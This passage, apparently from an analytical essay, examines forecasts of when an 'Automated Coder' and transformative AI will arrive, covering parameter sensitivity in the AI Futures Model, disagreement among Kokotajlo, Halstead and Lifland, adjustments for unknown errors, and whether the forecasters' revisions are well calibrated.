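|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 7.3 orders | 10.9 years |
| 3x a year | 5.1 orders | 5.0 years |
| 10x a year | 2.0 orders | 1.3 years |

Forecasts that start from a trend are less protected against errors about algorithmic progress when growth changes. Suppose that the growth rate of compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, halves while algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The wait of 69 months, or 5.8 years, becomes 7.9 years if algorithms have been supplying 3x a year, but only 7.0 years if they have been supplying 10x. The forecaster again needs to know how much of the progress came from algorithms, though confusing these two rates now shifts the date by less than a year.

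### How sensitive is the AI Futures Model?

The AI Futures Model starts from a trend in the time horizon, so its most troublesome input is the parameter for whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. In Kwa's note for METR, changing this parameter moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A small calculation shows how one number can do this. Let the first doubling take four months and each later one take k times as long as the one before. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working year takes 11 doublings, so:

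total months = 4 × (1 − k^11) / (1 − k)

| k | Time for 11 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 27 months |
| 1.0 | 44 months |
| 1.1 | 74 months |
| 1.2 | 129 months |

A change of 10% in k is hard to detect over a few doublings but has large effects over eleven. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too loosely defined to estimate k precisely.

Varying the parameters cannot reveal mistakes in a model's equations. With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind AI 2027 had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. Its replacement gave December 2031. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference:

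| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in a company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

New measurements of the time horizon account for only 0.6 years of the change in the forecast date. Changes to the forecasters' model account for far more. The old equations implied, without anyone noticing, that software research doesn't get harder as software improves. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

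Fixing a real mistake doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The largest correction lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps researchers, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded that the new estimate was too low.

### Three forecasters with the same model

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each published a distribution for the arrival of an Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

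| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three distributions are five months apart, the medians about two years and the late ends forty years. Part of this widening follows arithmetically from slow growth rates, and the rest comes from differences in how much each forecaster trusts the model. When Halstead ran the model, it gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

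All three forecasters would give similar advice to someone deciding what to do in 2027. But a pension fund planning for the 2050s would get very different advice depending on which forecaster it followed, and the model they share does little to help it choose between them.

### Should unknown errors make a forecast later?

In December 2025, the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030. He published a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he chose the later date mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had when the errors in the old model were found. Kokotajlo also moved his median later out of caution, from 2029 to 2030.

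A data shortage is a reason to expect delay, but an unknown mistake could make a forecast too early or too late. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that because of factors missing from Cotra's model, transformative AI could arrive much later or much sooner than the model implied. For example, it might arrive later if suitable training environments are extremely hard to provide, or sooner if a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience makes most of the trial and error unnecessary.

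Greater uncertainty should therefore widen a forecast at both ends. Imagine a forecaster whose median wait is five years, with probabilities that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the width of the curve has these effects:

| | 80% range of 2.5 to 10 years | 80% range of 1.25 to 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 5% | 20% |
| Median wait | 5 years | 5 years |
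| Mean wait | 5.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Chance of a wait over 15 years | 2% | 15% |

The chance of a very early arrival quadruples, although the median stays the same. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that flaws in a forecast are not a reason to relax, since the correct date might be earlier than the forecast.

Moving the median requires evidence about which direction the errors usually go. Planners tend to overlook steps, and overlooked steps add time, which supports Lifland's practice. Most of the record since 2020 instead supports moving the median earlier. Cotra's large error and several of her smaller ones made her date too late. Hobbhahn's personal median in 2022 was 2041, five years later than his version of the model gave, because he allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions. By December 2023 he expected AGI in 2030 or earlier. But these comparisons are with later forecasts,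 which could also be wrong.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about 2025 and 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

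Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts fell outside his stated range, both because he had expected too little progress. He had assumed that progress would settle between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower earlier trend, but it stayed on the fast one.

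That is good evidence that forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities, but weaker evidence that they have underestimated its effects on the world. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic growth by now, so a forecaster of transformative AI has less reason than a forecaster of an Automated Coder to move the date earlier.

### Are the forecasters well calibrated?

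A detailed scenario can be scored before its final date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff begins about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would begin after about 31 months, in late 2027. At 75%, it would begin after about 27 months, in mid-2027.

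Progress varied widely across the measures behind the single percentage. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging all the predictions individually, instead of by category, gave 75% even in February.

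In February, the speed-up of research was among the measures that lagged behind the scenario. By November, according to METR's evidence, it was five months ahead. Estimates of the pace can evidently change almost as fast as the forecasts that depend on them.

The forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder have moved like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
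| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | end of 2027 or earlier | end of 2027 or earlier |

The last row is an inference, based on the fact that both forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and that in their model an Automated Coder arrives before that. The AI Futures Project gives slightly earlier starting points for the April revision, late 2029 and early 2032. In April 2025, before any of these forecasts, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so his dates first moved later and then earlier.

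Forecasters can reasonably revise their forecasts often, because they should respond to evidence. But if their probabilities are well calibrated, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move that way, which it did. Strictly, he should have included the expected change in his forecast at once.

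Calibration also limits how often large revisions should happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability p, the chance that they will later give it a probability of q or more is at most p/q. The event must happen at least a fraction q of the time after the forecast gets that high, so a higher chance of reaching q would make the event's overall probability exceed p.

Lifland's December 2025 percentiles imply a chance of perhaps 15% for an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. Eleven months later he put it above 50%. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% would later reach 50% at most 30% of the time (0.15 / 0.5), so one such jump doesn't prove overconfidence. Kokotajlo's similar change adds little evidence, because the same model and METR report influenced both men.

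The model itself did worse, giving less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, to a research speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred three months later. A calibrated model would miss that badly about one time in 25, but this model's range was probably too narrow. Both that conclusion and the November revision depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the true figure is 1.3x, the low end of what METR thought plausible, the model's miss would be much smaller and the revision would be too large.
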